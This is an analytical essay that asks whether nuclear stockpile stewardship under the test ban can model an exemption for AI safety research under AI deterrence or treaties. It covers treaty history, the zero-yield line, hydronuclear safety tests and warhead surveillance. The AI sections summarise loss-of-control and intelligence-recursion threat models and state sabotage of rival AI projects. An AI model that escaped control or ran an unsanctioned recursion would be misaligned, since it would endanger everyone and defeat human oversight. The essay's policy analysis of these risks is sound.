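# Nuclear stockpile stewardship as a model for permitted AI safety research

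## The test ban, AI deterrence and the argument for a safety exemption

Stockpile stewardship is a nuclear-armed state's programme for keeping its existing warheads safe and reliable without detonating them. The United States has run one since 1993. It complements the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions but allows states to study their warheads through computer simulation and experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction.

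Some writers on artificial intelligence now want rival states to restrain one another's most dangerous AI projects by threat or by treaty. Anyone who wants this has to decide what happens to AI safety research, which is work on getting AI systems to do what people intend and on detecting when they don't. A safety research exemption would let that work continue while states limit other AI development. Stockpile stewardship looks like a ready-made model for such an exemption. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison, so the four premises at the end of this introduction are a reconstruction of what the argument needs and should not be attributed to any particular advocate.

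### How a nuclear weapon works

When a neutron hits a nucleus of plutonium-239 or uranium-235, the nucleus can split, which is called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Some of these neutrons escape through the surface of the metal or are absorbed by nuclei without splitting them. If each fission causes, on average, less than one more, the assembly is subcritical and the reaction dies out. If each causes more than one, the assembly is supercritical and the reaction grows.

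The energy released by a fission chain reaction grows exponentially. In an idealised case, every fission causes two more and each generation lasts ten billionths of a second. Starting from a single fission, about 77 generations release as much energy as 1,000 tons of TNT, enough to wreck a town centre, in less than a millionth of a second. (Weapon designers state the energy release, or yield, as a weight of TNT; 1,000 tons is a kiloton.) Twenty generations earlier, or a fifth of a microsecond, the total was a million times smaller, about one kilogram of TNT, which would wreck a room.

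A nuclear weapon has to take its material from subcritical to supercritical quickly, before the heat blows the material apart. Most designs do this by implosion. Chemical high explosive surrounds a central pit, typically a hollow shell of plutonium, and drives it inward, compressing the metal. A neutron in denser metal is more likely to hit a nucleus before it escapes, so the compressed plutonium becomes supercritical.

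In a modern thermonuclear warhead, this imploding fission device is only the first stage, called the primary. Its radiation compresses a second stage, the secondary, which holds fusion fuel and usually supplies most of the yield. If the primary's yield falls well short, the secondary does not ignite and the warhead largely fails. Much of the worry about old warheads is therefore about their primaries, particularly whether an ageing pit will still implode as intended. Part of the answer depends on how plutonium behaves when shocked by chemical explosives, which experimenters can study without a nuclear explosion. Experiments that shock plutonium or uranium in this way without reaching a self-sustaining chain reaction are called subcritical experiments.

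### The treaty and the moratoria

A ban on all nuclear testing was an old aim by 1996. A 1963 treaty had banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, and a treaty signed in 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. President Carter then came close to a complete ban. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016), he gave way to people who argued that the United States had to keep testing, partly to maintain confidence in its existing weapons. President Clinton faced the same objection in 1993. He accepted that tests had benefits for safety and reliability but judged that the damage to nonproliferation would outweigh them, and he promised to find other ways to maintain confidence in the warheads, which became the stewardship program. Carter's attempt had failed for lack of an answer to the reliability argument, and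 this is a large part of why the work permitted under stewardship matters to the history of the treaty.

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, and states began signing two weeks later. By July 2026, when Tonga joined, 188 states had signed and 179 had ratified, according to Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*. The treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by all 44 listed states, those with nuclear weapons or nuclear technology at the time of the negotiations, and nine of those ratifications are missing. According to the Korea Times, in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), the United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed; and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

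The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when ratification needed 67 votes in favour. Russia ratified it in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023. Its foreign ministry says this put Russia on the same legal footing as the United States, and that Russia still considers itself bound and still observes the testing moratorium the Soviet Union declared in 1990 (statement carried by the state outlet Sputnik in *Amenaza directa a la moratoria*, 2026).

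Nuclear testing is therefore restrained by voluntary moratoria and by whatever duty a signatory has not to undermine the treaty. In the United States, a 1992 statute forbids underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since then, so the statutory ban has lapsed by its own terms. The American moratorium now rests on the policy of successive presidents, and the country maintains the ability to resume testing within 24 to 36 months of an order.

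Still, countries now rarely test nuclear weapons. They have carried out more than 2,000 tests since 1945, but the head of the treaty organisation told the General Assembly in August 2026 that fewer than twelve had taken place in the past three decades. North Korea carried out the last confirmed test in 2017.

This is less certain to last than it was a few years ago. In October 2025 President Trump said that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and he accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny. By December the Congressional Research Service could not say whether or how policy would change. In October 2026 Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group that supports the treaty, still described a resumption of testing as only a threat in *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Russia promises to test if the United States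 does. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, said in mid-November 2026 that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, as Comănescu reported in *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026).

The treaty's unresolved legal status also limits verification. A global network of sensors already monitors for explosions, but short-notice inspections on the ground can't begin until the treaty is in force. For now, inspectors can only practise. In Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), the treaty organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that some 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were searching part of Namibia in November 2026 for evidence that their colleagues had planted.

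Not every state accepts the permitted work as legitimate. Iran, one of the nine, has complained that American subcritical experiments are inconsistent with the provisions and spirit of the treaty, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*.

### Two ways of restraining AI projects

The best-known proposal for restraint by threat is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.) The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It argues that if one state races to build such a system and loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the state keeps control, it may be able to dictate terms to everyone else. Rivals lose in both cases,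 so they have a motive to wreck the project before it is finished.

A state could act against a rival's AI project in increasingly aggressive ways, starting with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often than they should, followed by open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such attacks are hard to prevent. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and burying one would make construction take three to five times as long without reducing the threat from insiders and hackers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and claim that it already describes the superpowers' situation. MAIM is an AI deterrence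 regime, in which states hold back from certain AI projects because rivals threaten sabotage or punishment.

*Superintelligence Strategy* applies the word "destabilizing" to bids for strategic monopoly (power enough to overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy) and to projects that risk a loss of control. It treats an "intelligence recursion", in which a population of AIs carries out AI research on its own and designs the next generation, as the most worrying route to both. Its example is an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper distinguishes this from research that people do with AI's help. It also argues that rivals should leave alone data centres that merely run consumer services. It would use the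 threat of sabotage as leverage to get inspections, so that states need not rely on spying alone to tell these data centres from those used for destabilizing projects.

Safety research falls between these categories. A laboratory that wanted to learn whether people can control a recursion might need very capable models, many chips and perhaps some automated research of its own. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion at scale without risking disaster, so the most informative experiment may be exactly what rivals fear. A rival's intelligence service might detect the chips and electricity use but not know their purpose. If it mistakes safety research for an attempt at a recursion, it could sabotage work that would have made both countries safer. A government that does want a recursion can also call its project safety research.

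The other approach is to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt this would work, since militaries want the hazardous capabilities that a moratorium would require them to give up, and without verification each side would suspect the other of working in secret and continue its own work. Others have still drawn up proposals. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys them and treats a cap on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, as the standard case. Calling this a "halt" is imprecise, because better data and algorithms would still improve AI systems under a fixed cap, though more slowly.

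Finke examines how such an agreement would end, which is hard to discuss without considering safety research. Most proposals foresee an end to the limits, and Finke assumes that signatories would lift them in stages, raising the cap each time they meet some condition. The condition could be a set date or progress in what Finke calls preparedness, which includes society's resilience to AI and research on alignment (making systems pursue the goals that people intend) and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). One draft agreement in the survey would require an established consensus among experts that methods for aligning superintelligence work. Finke proposes that the signatories set up a new organisation at the start, which would specify, after a fixed period, the conditions under which AI development can safely proceed.

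If signatories ban safety research too, they may never meet an exit condition of this sort. If they permit anything labelled safety research, companies will have a reason to give other work that label. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to satisfy an exit condition regardless of its original intent, and they would probably treat an exemption the same way. Some authors want humanity never to build certain kinds of AI, which would make an exit condition irrelevant, but the systems already in use would presumably still need safety work.

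Negotiators could write a safety exemption into the text of an AI treaty. Under deterrence, which has no text, the exemption could only be an understanding about which projects rivals leave alone. This differs less from the nuclear case than it seems to, because the test ban itself currently depends on moratoria and declarations.

### The argument in four premises

States with strong reasons to distrust one another gave up nuclear test explosions but continued their safety work. According to the argument for a safety exemption, AI rivals could give up dangerous projects and continue safety work on similar terms. This conclusion depends on four conditions that must be at least roughly true of both the test ban and AI.

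1. The parties can define the forbidden thing by a line that all sides read alike. In the nuclear case the line is the self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. If two states draw it in different places, each can keep faithfully to its own version and look like a cheat to the other.

2. Work below the line is enough for the safety purpose. A state that cannot vouch for its warheads without exploding one has a standing reason to explode one. In the same way, researchers who cannot make AI systems safe from below the line have a reason to cross it, and a respectable one.

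3. Work below the line does not deliver the advantage that the ban exists to deny. Otherwise the exemption is the arms race under another name, and a state that uses it honestly may still frighten its rivals.

4. Rivals can tell on which side of the line an activity falls. They need not see everything, but they have to see enough that cheating is risky and that honest work doesn't look like cheating.

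If all four conditions hold, an exemption can be stable. A state can stay below the line without giving up safety, its permitted work gives it no forbidden advantage, and its rivals can see enough of that work to leave it alone.

The premises are separate claims. A line can be clearly defined even if nobody outside the laboratory can tell whether it has been crossed. The premises are also in tension, because a higher line allows more safety work but is likely to allow more of the forbidden advantage as well, while a lower line restricts both. Some line may allow enough safety work without allowing harm, but the argument does not guarantee that such a line exists, and for a given technology there may be none.

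## The zero-yield line between forbidden and permitted experiments

The treaty's core obligation is in Article I, where each state promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Each state must also prevent such explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control, and must not cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere. The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", so the first premise, that all sides read the line alike, depends on what the parties took the term to mean.

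The negotiators based the sentence on the 1963 treaty. According to the State Department's analysis of Article I, which went to Congress with the treaty in 1997, "or any other nuclear explosion" was included to cover explosions for peaceful purposes. Any nuclear explosion can have military benefits, so without the phrase a state could have tested weapons and called the tests peaceful. For much of the negotiation, China wanted to keep peaceful explosions legal, but it got only a clause that lets a review conference consider them later and recommend an amendment by consensus.

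The treaty therefore bans nuclear explosions whatever their purpose. This matters to anyone who wants to copy it, because it has no exemption for safety work. It allows warhead maintenance because maintenance involves no nuclear explosion, and a safety test that causes one breaches the treaty. Preparing for a test is also allowed. Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. The negotiators rejected this as unnecessary, too hard to define and too costly to verify, and the United States wanted to be able to resume testing if it ever withdrew.

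The State Department says the treaty lacks a definition because the United States decided at the outset that one was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. *Hydronuclear Testing and the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Cochran and Paine, 1994) gives a more self-interested reason, that the nuclear-weapon states hoped to continue very small nuclear tests. Cochran and Paine both worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group that wanted a strict ban. By their account, the states planned to settle among themselves which activities the treaty allowed, and the conference chairman would then read their understanding into the record as the authoritative interpretation. Nobody knew what legal force this would have, and the five states disagreed widely about what to allow.

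The zero-yield standard fills the gap. As the United States words it, the treaty bans "any test that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind".

### Why criticality makes a sharper line than energy

Let k be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If k is below 1, a single fission leads on average to a total of 1 + k + k² + … fissions, counting the first, and this adds up to

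M = 1/(1 − k).

In a chain reaction, k is the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron produces. One supplied neutron leads to a total of 10 neutrons, counting itself, when k = 0.9, and 100 when k = 0.99. As long as k is below 1, the total is a fixed multiple of the neutrons supplied, and the reaction dies out when the supply stops. At k = 1 the total has no limit, and above 1 the reaction grows until the metal has expanded enough to bring k back below 1.

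The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Hydronuclear Testing or a Comprehensive Test Ban?* describes how fast the chain reaction grows. If k stays constant, the number of neutrons rises as e^(αt), where α = (k − 1)/τ and τ is the time between generations. One e-folding is growth by a factor of e, or about 2.72. A fission releases about 6.9 × 10⁻¹² calories and a kilogram of TNT releases a million calories, so matching the TNT takes about 1.45 × 10¹⁷ fissions. Starting from a single fission, the reaction needs ln(1.45 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 39.5 e-foldings to reach that level. A kiloton is a million times as much energy but takes only ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 more e-foldings. A device that has released as much energy as a kilogram of TNT has therefore gone through about three-quarters of the e-foldings needed for a kiloton.

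This makes small yields hard to aim for. If a designer plans a one-kilogram shot and the growth rate is 10 percent higher than calculated, the reaction goes through almost four extra e-foldings in the same time, and the yield is about 50 kilograms. If the rate is 20 percent too high, the yield is nearly three tons. (These figures ignore the expansion of the core, which begins at around a ton.) Errors matter much less in a subcritical experiment. If the plan was k = 0.9 and the true value is 0.95, M goes from 10 to 20 and the reaction still dies out. A state can therefore keep a promise to stay subcritical by leaving itself a margin of error, but if it promises to stay under an energy limit, its scientists may far exceed that limit by mistake.

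The energy scale has no obvious cutoff either. The same paper gives the example of a 4-kilogram plutonium core. The metal has melted by the time the yield reaches the equivalent of 0.2 kilograms of TNT, and it has vaporised by 1.4 kilograms. At 4 kilograms, the core has released as much energy as its own weight in chemical explosive. Electrons begin to come off the atoms in quantity at about 30 kilograms, and fusion can start at about 300 tons. One could defend any of these points as the start of an explosion. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, suggested defining it by the comparison with chemical explosive. That definition would have permitted every experiment in the history, and it would permit larger yields from larger cores.

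Using criticality as the line avoids this bargaining, but outsiders may have no way of noticing when an experiment crosses it. A device that is barely supercritical for an instant may release less energy than a firecracker. C. Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia weapons laboratory, raised this problem with the Senate in 1999. He said that if the United States kept to zero while others tested up to the limit of detection, it would be at "an intolerable disadvantage", as the Federation of American Scientists reports. A higher threshold would have met his objection, but it would have been an arbitrary number and would have permitted more testing.

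### What falls on each side

Subcritical experiments are on the permitted side because k stays below 1 throughout. The United States had conducted 34 under its moratorium by August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American government considers them lawful, and the legal scholar Christopher Evans also concludes in *Remedying the Limitations of the CTBT?* that the treaty does not cover them. Before the first two, Holog and Rebound, outside scientists reviewed the plans and the peer review of whether the assemblies would stay subcritical (Drell, Dyson and colleagues, *Subcritical Experiments*, 1997).

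Hydronuclear experiments are on the forbidden side. Their designers remove some of the plutonium or uranium from a weapon-like assembly, often replacing it with a non-fissile isotope to preserve the shape. Chemical explosive then compresses the core until k is just above 1. The reaction grows slowly for an instant before the metal expands and shuts it down, typically with a yield below a few kilograms of TNT. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), in its April 2026 briefing paper on nuclear testing, says these experiments violate the treaty because it is a zero-yield ban.

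Laser fusion is permitted for a different reason. Lasers heat a tiny pellet until its nuclei fuse, and because fusion does not spread through a neutron chain reaction, k does not apply. The United States relies instead on a statement it made in 1975 at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said that setting off reactions in millimetre-sized pellets with lasers or particle beams does not make the apparatus a nuclear explosive device, provided the energy is contained in a vessel that survives.

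A fast burst reactor is designed to go supercritical briefly, producing a pulse of neutrons before the fuel heats up, expands and stops the reaction. Taken literally, the zero-yield standard would forbid this, along with raising the power of an ordinary reactor. But the State Department's analysis lists burst reactors and power reactors among the activities that the treaty does not prohibit, since neither involves an explosion. The criticality test therefore applies only to experiments that use chemical explosives to compress nuclear material as a weapon does. For other activities, negotiators still rely on a common-sense idea of what an explosion is.

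A treaty could have defined the zero-yield line explicitly. Cochran and Paine (1995), in *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, proposed to ban any release of nuclear energy that comes from assembling or compressing fissile or fusion material with chemical explosives or propellants. This ban would not cover reactors or laser fusion. But it would prohibit a subcritical experiment that produces even a few fissions, unless the parties set a minimum yield in grams of TNT equivalent, and they would then be bargaining over energy again.

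There is already some uncertainty just below the line. *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites* (von Hippel, 2020) describes American plans to compress plutonium to a k of about 0.95, where 1 is critical, and hit it with a burst of neutrons. The target was ten billion fissions, which release about 0.3 joules, the energy in 0.07 milligrams of chemical explosive. The experimenters can work out how close to critical the plutonium came from how the reaction dies away. Von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubts that the negotiators ever discussed such experiments. He also argues that the equipment, which costs more than a billion dollars, gives the United States what Russia or China could get far more cheaply from hydronuclear experiments. Rivals may therefore resent where the line is drawn even if they accept that it is clear.

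### Safety tests that could explode

The line is hardest to apply to tests of weapon safety. Most early fission weapons kept some or all of their nuclear material apart from the chemical explosive until use, so an accident could not bring a critical mass together. This changed in the mid-1950s with boosting, in which a little deuterium and tritium gas fuses inside the imploding core and floods it with neutrons. Boosted primaries were smaller and lighter, but keeping the nuclear material and explosive separate was difficult and sometimes impossible. If a crash or a bullet set off the explosive at one point, the lopsided implosion might still make the core supercritical.

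A weapon is one-point safe if detonating its high explosive at a single point won't produce an appreciable nuclear yield. Under the American standard, according to Cochran and Paine, such a detonation must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds (1.8 kilograms) of TNT.

Computers of the 1950s could not determine whether a design met such a requirement, so designers detonated the explosive at one point in a real device. The yield was essentially zero if the design was safe, but could reach tons if it was not. More than a third of the 29 tests of boosted designs that Los Alamos carried out between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests. The United States has acknowledged 88 safety tests in all, and Cochran and Paine report that some exceeded four pounds by tens or hundreds of tons. Four pounds and a hundred tons are only about eleven e-foldings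 apart, so a modest error in the predicted growth rate could explain such a miss. A government could therefore order one of these tests expecting no yield and find out afterwards that it had set off a nuclear explosion.

The United States stopped testing on 31 October 1958 with the problem unsolved. According to Thorn and Westervelt, two Los Alamos designers, Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, reported in June 1959 that safety seemed to depend critically on the point where the detonation started. Earlier tests had tried only some of the points, so a weapon that had passed might still be unsafe. The finding cast doubt on four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958. The military halted production of some and restricted how crews could handle them.

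Los Alamos proposed a series of shots, starting with too little nuclear material for any reaction and adding slightly more each time until instruments detected a multiplying but still subcritical reaction. The series would end below an agreed energy limit, and the laboratory could work out from the results how the full weapon would behave. Norris Bradbury, the laboratory's director, wanted assurance that the President understood what he was approving. Bradbury wrote that his staff had to be confident that the work was "honest and consistent with established national policy". President Eisenhower approved the series and set the energy limit at one pound. On 31 December 1959, Bradbury received word that such experiments were "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

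The laboratory fired the first shot on 12 January 1960 and had carried out 35 by the time the programme ended in 1961. The early series took place at depths of 50 to 100 feet. Its sister laboratory at Livermore carried out a smaller number in Nevada. Most yields were on the order of a thousandth or a hundredth of a pound, and the largest was four-tenths of a pound. The public heard almost nothing about the experiments until Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, published a memoir in 1976. The Soviet Union did similar work at some point, and Russian sources described numerous implosion experiments with yields under 100 kilograms.

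The experiments showed that one stockpiled weapon needed a safer design. By luck, the laboratory had already tested such a design at full yield before the moratorium, so the weapons could be refitted. When a B-52 later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one of its bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimated that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the refit. Another weapon had no tested alternative. The experiments showed what a safe version would look like but not how powerful it would be, so the change had to wait until full testing resumed.

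Thorn and Westervelt conclude that a country which relies on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble under a test ban. They worked for a laboratory with an interest in testing, but the delayed weapon is good evidence for their point. Their history also helps the other side, because only a few of the 35 experiments reached criticality, so most would probably be lawful under the zero-yield standard. However, the standard would not allow experimenters to misjudge the next increment.

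The safety programme also came to serve other purposes. Los Alamos used the same method to measure how plutonium and uranium behave under pressure, and the shot with the largest yield was a criticality experiment on a modified unboosted weapon. Cochran and Paine conclude from the laboratory's record that at least one experiment helped develop a low-yield battlefield warhead. The exception for safety began little more than a year into the moratorium and included weapons work before the moratorium ended.

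### From low-yield allowances to zero

This experience shaped what the United States asked for later. During President Carter's talks with Britain and the Soviet Union, American officials decided after long argument that a ban should permit experiments with yields of up to 100 pounds, far above anything in the Los Alamos series. By April 1995 each of the five recognised nuclear powers had its own position. The table lists these positions as Cochran and Paine reported them from confidential talks, so the entries are second-hand, especially those for Britain and China.

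| State | Yield it wanted to keep | What tests of that size offer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 lb (1.8 kg) | One-point safety tests and data on nuclear materials |
| Britain | About 100 lb (45 kg) | The same, with clearer signals and more room for error |
| Russia | Tens of tons | For a newcomer, lighter fission weapons for missiles and aircraft |
| France | 100 to 200 tons | A partial check that a new boosted design works |
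| China | Depended on the others | If there was any threshold, substantial yields to make up for weaker computing and test data |

The largest figure is about 100,000 times the smallest. Each state asked for an amount that suited its own laboratories, as one would expect when the physics gives no reason to choose a particular number. China had reason to prefer no allowance to a small one it might be unable to use. The Acronym Institute says Beijing feared it lacked the technology for hydronuclear experiments and therefore wanted the treaty to ban any nuclear weapon test "which releases nuclear energy".

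The American government was divided over the four-pound limit. Some officials in the Pentagon and the State Department favoured a limit of 300 tonnes, and according to a later Livermore history, the Defense Department preferred 500 tons. The technical reason for 500 tons was that a test of that size shows whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn, which lets designers estimate whether a primary will reach full yield.

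In the summer of 1995, JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, examined these options in *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995). The panel accepted that 500-ton tests could add to long-term confidence, but only if they continued indefinitely and used the remanufactured weapons themselves. Allowing such tests would turn a comprehensive ban into a treaty with a threshold. Tests of up to 100 tons would give a partial and possibly misleading picture. Hydronuclear experiments required such drastic changes to the primary that nobody had made a persuasive case for using them to detect small losses of performance. They could confirm one-point safety, but the panel saw no present or expected need for this. It wanted the treaty to allow explosive experiments that stay below criticality. If a really serious fault appeared, a useful test would need a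 yield above about ten kilotons, and the United States could withdraw from the treaty to conduct it.

The panel made a zero-yield limit acceptable by showing that allowing small tests would bring little benefit. But its argument was about American weapons. The panel assumed that the United States would develop no new designs, and it drew on more than 1,000 past tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types. A state with fewer past tests might have valued a small allowance more.

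The panel reported on 3 August 1995, and Clinton announced eight days later that he would seek a zero-yield treaty. Franklin Miller, a senior Pentagon official at the time, described a more contentious process at a symposium recorded in Trachtenberg (2026), *Should the United States Resume Nuclear Testing?*. Miller had proposed allowing extremely low-yield tests, which he calls "whisper boosting". He says that the British and French leaders wrote to Clinton in support and that the weapons laboratories' directors were in favour until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary threatened their budgets. This is the account of someone who lost the argument, and he is imprecise about the origin of stewardship, which he presents as Clinton's compensation for the decision although the programme dates from 1993. If he is right about the pressure, though, the directors' support for zero yield is weaker evidence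 that the laboratories thought it was enough.

### Whether Moscow and Beijing accepted the same line

Miller also says the treaty left zero yield undefined. By his account, the United States sent the other four powers a note with its interpretation near the end of the negotiations, and Britain and France sent similar notes. Russia and China did not answer, which he takes as a rejection. He concludes that neither can be accused of violating the treaty, even though he believes both have carried out very small tests.

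The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* takes the opposite view. Citing State Department fact sheets, this group of American, German and Russian experts states that the negotiators agreed to ban any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. But von Hippel reports that in 2019 the State Department acknowledged that American efforts had produced no "documented agreement" among the nuclear powers on what a nuclear explosion is, so Miller is right, though only about the lack of documentation.

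His inference from silence is weaker because Russia did not stay silent. Von Hippel quotes its chief negotiator, Grigory Berdennikov, as saying in 2005 that the treaty permits explosive experiments only if they are "purely chemical". Britain's ambassador to the United Nations had ruled out test explosions with "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small", and a senior French senator described the permitted experiments as involving no nuclear chain reaction. Taken literally, these statements are all stricter than the American one. All four exclude hydronuclear experiments, but they differ on experiments below criticality, where an American experiment irradiated with neutrons satisfies the American wording and arguably violates the Russian one.

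When the United States accused Russia of improper testing in 2019, White House official Tim Morrison said that Russia had acted against "its own statements regarding the scope of its obligations", according to the Arms Control Association. That charge makes little sense if Russia had never accepted a limit.

There is less evidence of how China interprets the ban. During negotiations, China proposed text that would have banned any release of nuclear energy, but the treaty does not contain it. In February 2026, The War Zone reported, an American official claimed that China had hidden tests because it "recognized these tests violate test ban commitments". If true, this would show that China reads the ban much as the United States does, but the claim comes from the United States, which is accusing China, and China denies testing.

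The first premise is therefore only roughly true of the test ban. The nuclear powers have a physical line that their scientists can calculate, and the United States, Britain, France and Russia have all said publicly that hydronuclear experiments cross it. But they have no common text defining the line, so a government that wants to move it can argue that it never agreed to the current one. The United States, which did the most to draw the line, may now cross it. In February 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, indicated that the country was ready to conduct low-yield tests to match those it attributes to China and Russia, according to a report carried by the Black Belt News Network.

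## How warheads are kept safe and reliable without explosions

The zero-yield standard forbids only the chain reaction, so a state can still take its warheads apart, fire their explosives and simulate their detonation. The second premise is that this work is enough to keep warheads safe and reliable. American law rests on the same premise. The U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Matters* calls for a programme that keeps the stockpile "safe, secure, and reliable without the use of underground nuclear weapons testing". Whether that is possible depends on what the explosions used to contribute.

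Nuclear tests contributed less to the upkeep of old weapons than one might expect. *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002), a report by a National Academy of Sciences committee, found that most tests served to develop new designs, and that only a small fraction of the designs exploded in Nevada were identical to those that entered service. In the last decade of testing, the United States exploded about one stockpile weapon a year to confirm that it worked, but all except two of these were newly built. Tests of new weapons checked production and could not reveal the effects of age. The committee noted that even when testing was legal, nobody had identified a need to explode stockpile weapons at regular intervals.

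### What engineers can still test directly

A modern American warhead has about 6,000 parts. The ban restricts tests only of the nuclear subsystem, which consists of the primary, the secondary and the parts around them inside the weapon case. Engineers can test the other parts, such as the radar fuzes, firing sets and parachutes, as often as they like, and most faults turn up in these parts.

A warhead's official reliability figure comes from a model that combines the failure rates of its parts. The model has historically treated the nuclear subsystem as 100 percent reliable, provided that the parts that fire it and supply its gas and neutrons work within their tolerances. The figure therefore depends entirely on parts that engineers can test. The 100 percent is an assumption based on tests of the original design, so the figure would not fall if a primary had aged badly.

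Safety also depends mostly on parts outside the nuclear subsystem. A switch called a strong link blocks the electrical path to the detonators and is built to stay open through a crash or fire. A weak link, such as a capacitor that fails early when heated, cuts off the power before the strong link can fail. One-point safety, however, depends on the primary itself. Calculation and past tests established it for every primary in the stockpile, and it should last as long as the design doesn't change.

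The ban rules out some safety improvements. Some older primaries use a conventional explosive that a violent impact can set off, scattering plutonium. Replacing it with an insensitive explosive requires a different primary design, and without nuclear testing the United States could certify one only if it had already tested a suitable design. The same applies to designs that would keep the plutonium apart from the explosive until the weapon is armed. The 2002 committee doubted that these changes would be worth their cost even if testing were legal. Still, it found that the United States could do little more under a ban than preserve the existing level of safety.

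### Taking warheads apart

The routine part of stewardship is surveillance. As of 2002, technicians withdrew 21 or 22 warheads of each type at random every two years, took them apart and inspected the pieces. Every year they also cut up the nuclear components of one warhead of each type. They ran extensive functional tests on the non-nuclear parts of about 70 percent of the sample. They rebuilt the rest with instruments in place of the nuclear subsystem, and the military flew them on real missiles and aircraft.

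The goal was a 90 percent chance of finding any flaw that affected at least a tenth of the warheads of one type. If a flaw affects exactly a tenth, each sampled warhead has a 0.9 chance of being free of it, and the chance that all 22 are free of it is 0.9²² ≈ 0.10. Rare flaws are much harder to find. A sample of 22 would miss a flaw in one warhead in a hundred about 80 percent of the time, and five such samples over ten years would still miss it a third of the time. Ageing is easier to detect because it tends to affect all warheads of similar age.

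Explosions never provided a statistical check because it would have required too many of them. By the same arithmetic, the United States would have had to explode 22 warheads of one type without a failure to establish with 90 percent confidence that nine in ten of that type work. It had eight nuclear designs in its active stockpile in 2002, so checking them all would have taken 176 explosions, and the results would have gone out of date as the weapons aged.

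### Imploding metal without a chain reaction

Inspection can show that a part has changed but not whether the change matters when the weapon implodes. Experimenters investigate this with hydrodynamic tests, so called because metal flows like a liquid under the pressure of an implosion. They build an imitation primary with a heavy metal such as depleted uranium or tantalum in place of the plutonium, detonate the explosive around it and take X-ray pictures as the shell collapses. They can then compare the shell's shape and timing with a simulation. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that it does this inside a sealed building at its Site 300 range, where it carried out its 200th explosive experiment in the 2025 fiscal year.

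A substitute metal doesn't behave exactly like plutonium, which changes its crystal structure under pressure in ways that are hard to predict, so the laboratories depend on subcritical experiments for data on plutonium driven by explosives. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), a Los Alamos magazine article, describes these experiments, which take place in tunnels nearly 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert. Workers drilled the shafts in 1968 for a nuclear test that never took place. In the 1990s, crews fired each experiment in a newly mined alcove and then sealed the alcove with grout. They now put the plutonium and explosive in a steel vessel about six feet across, which contains the debris, and then entomb the vessel at the end of a tunnel.

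Since 2003 a pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus has photographed the plutonium as it moves. The images show its speed, its density and how symmetrically it implodes. Other instruments take further measurements, and one experiment in May 2024 recorded more than 200 channels of data, according to Nevada National Security Sites' *NNSA successfully executes subcritical experiment at NNSS' PULSE facility*.

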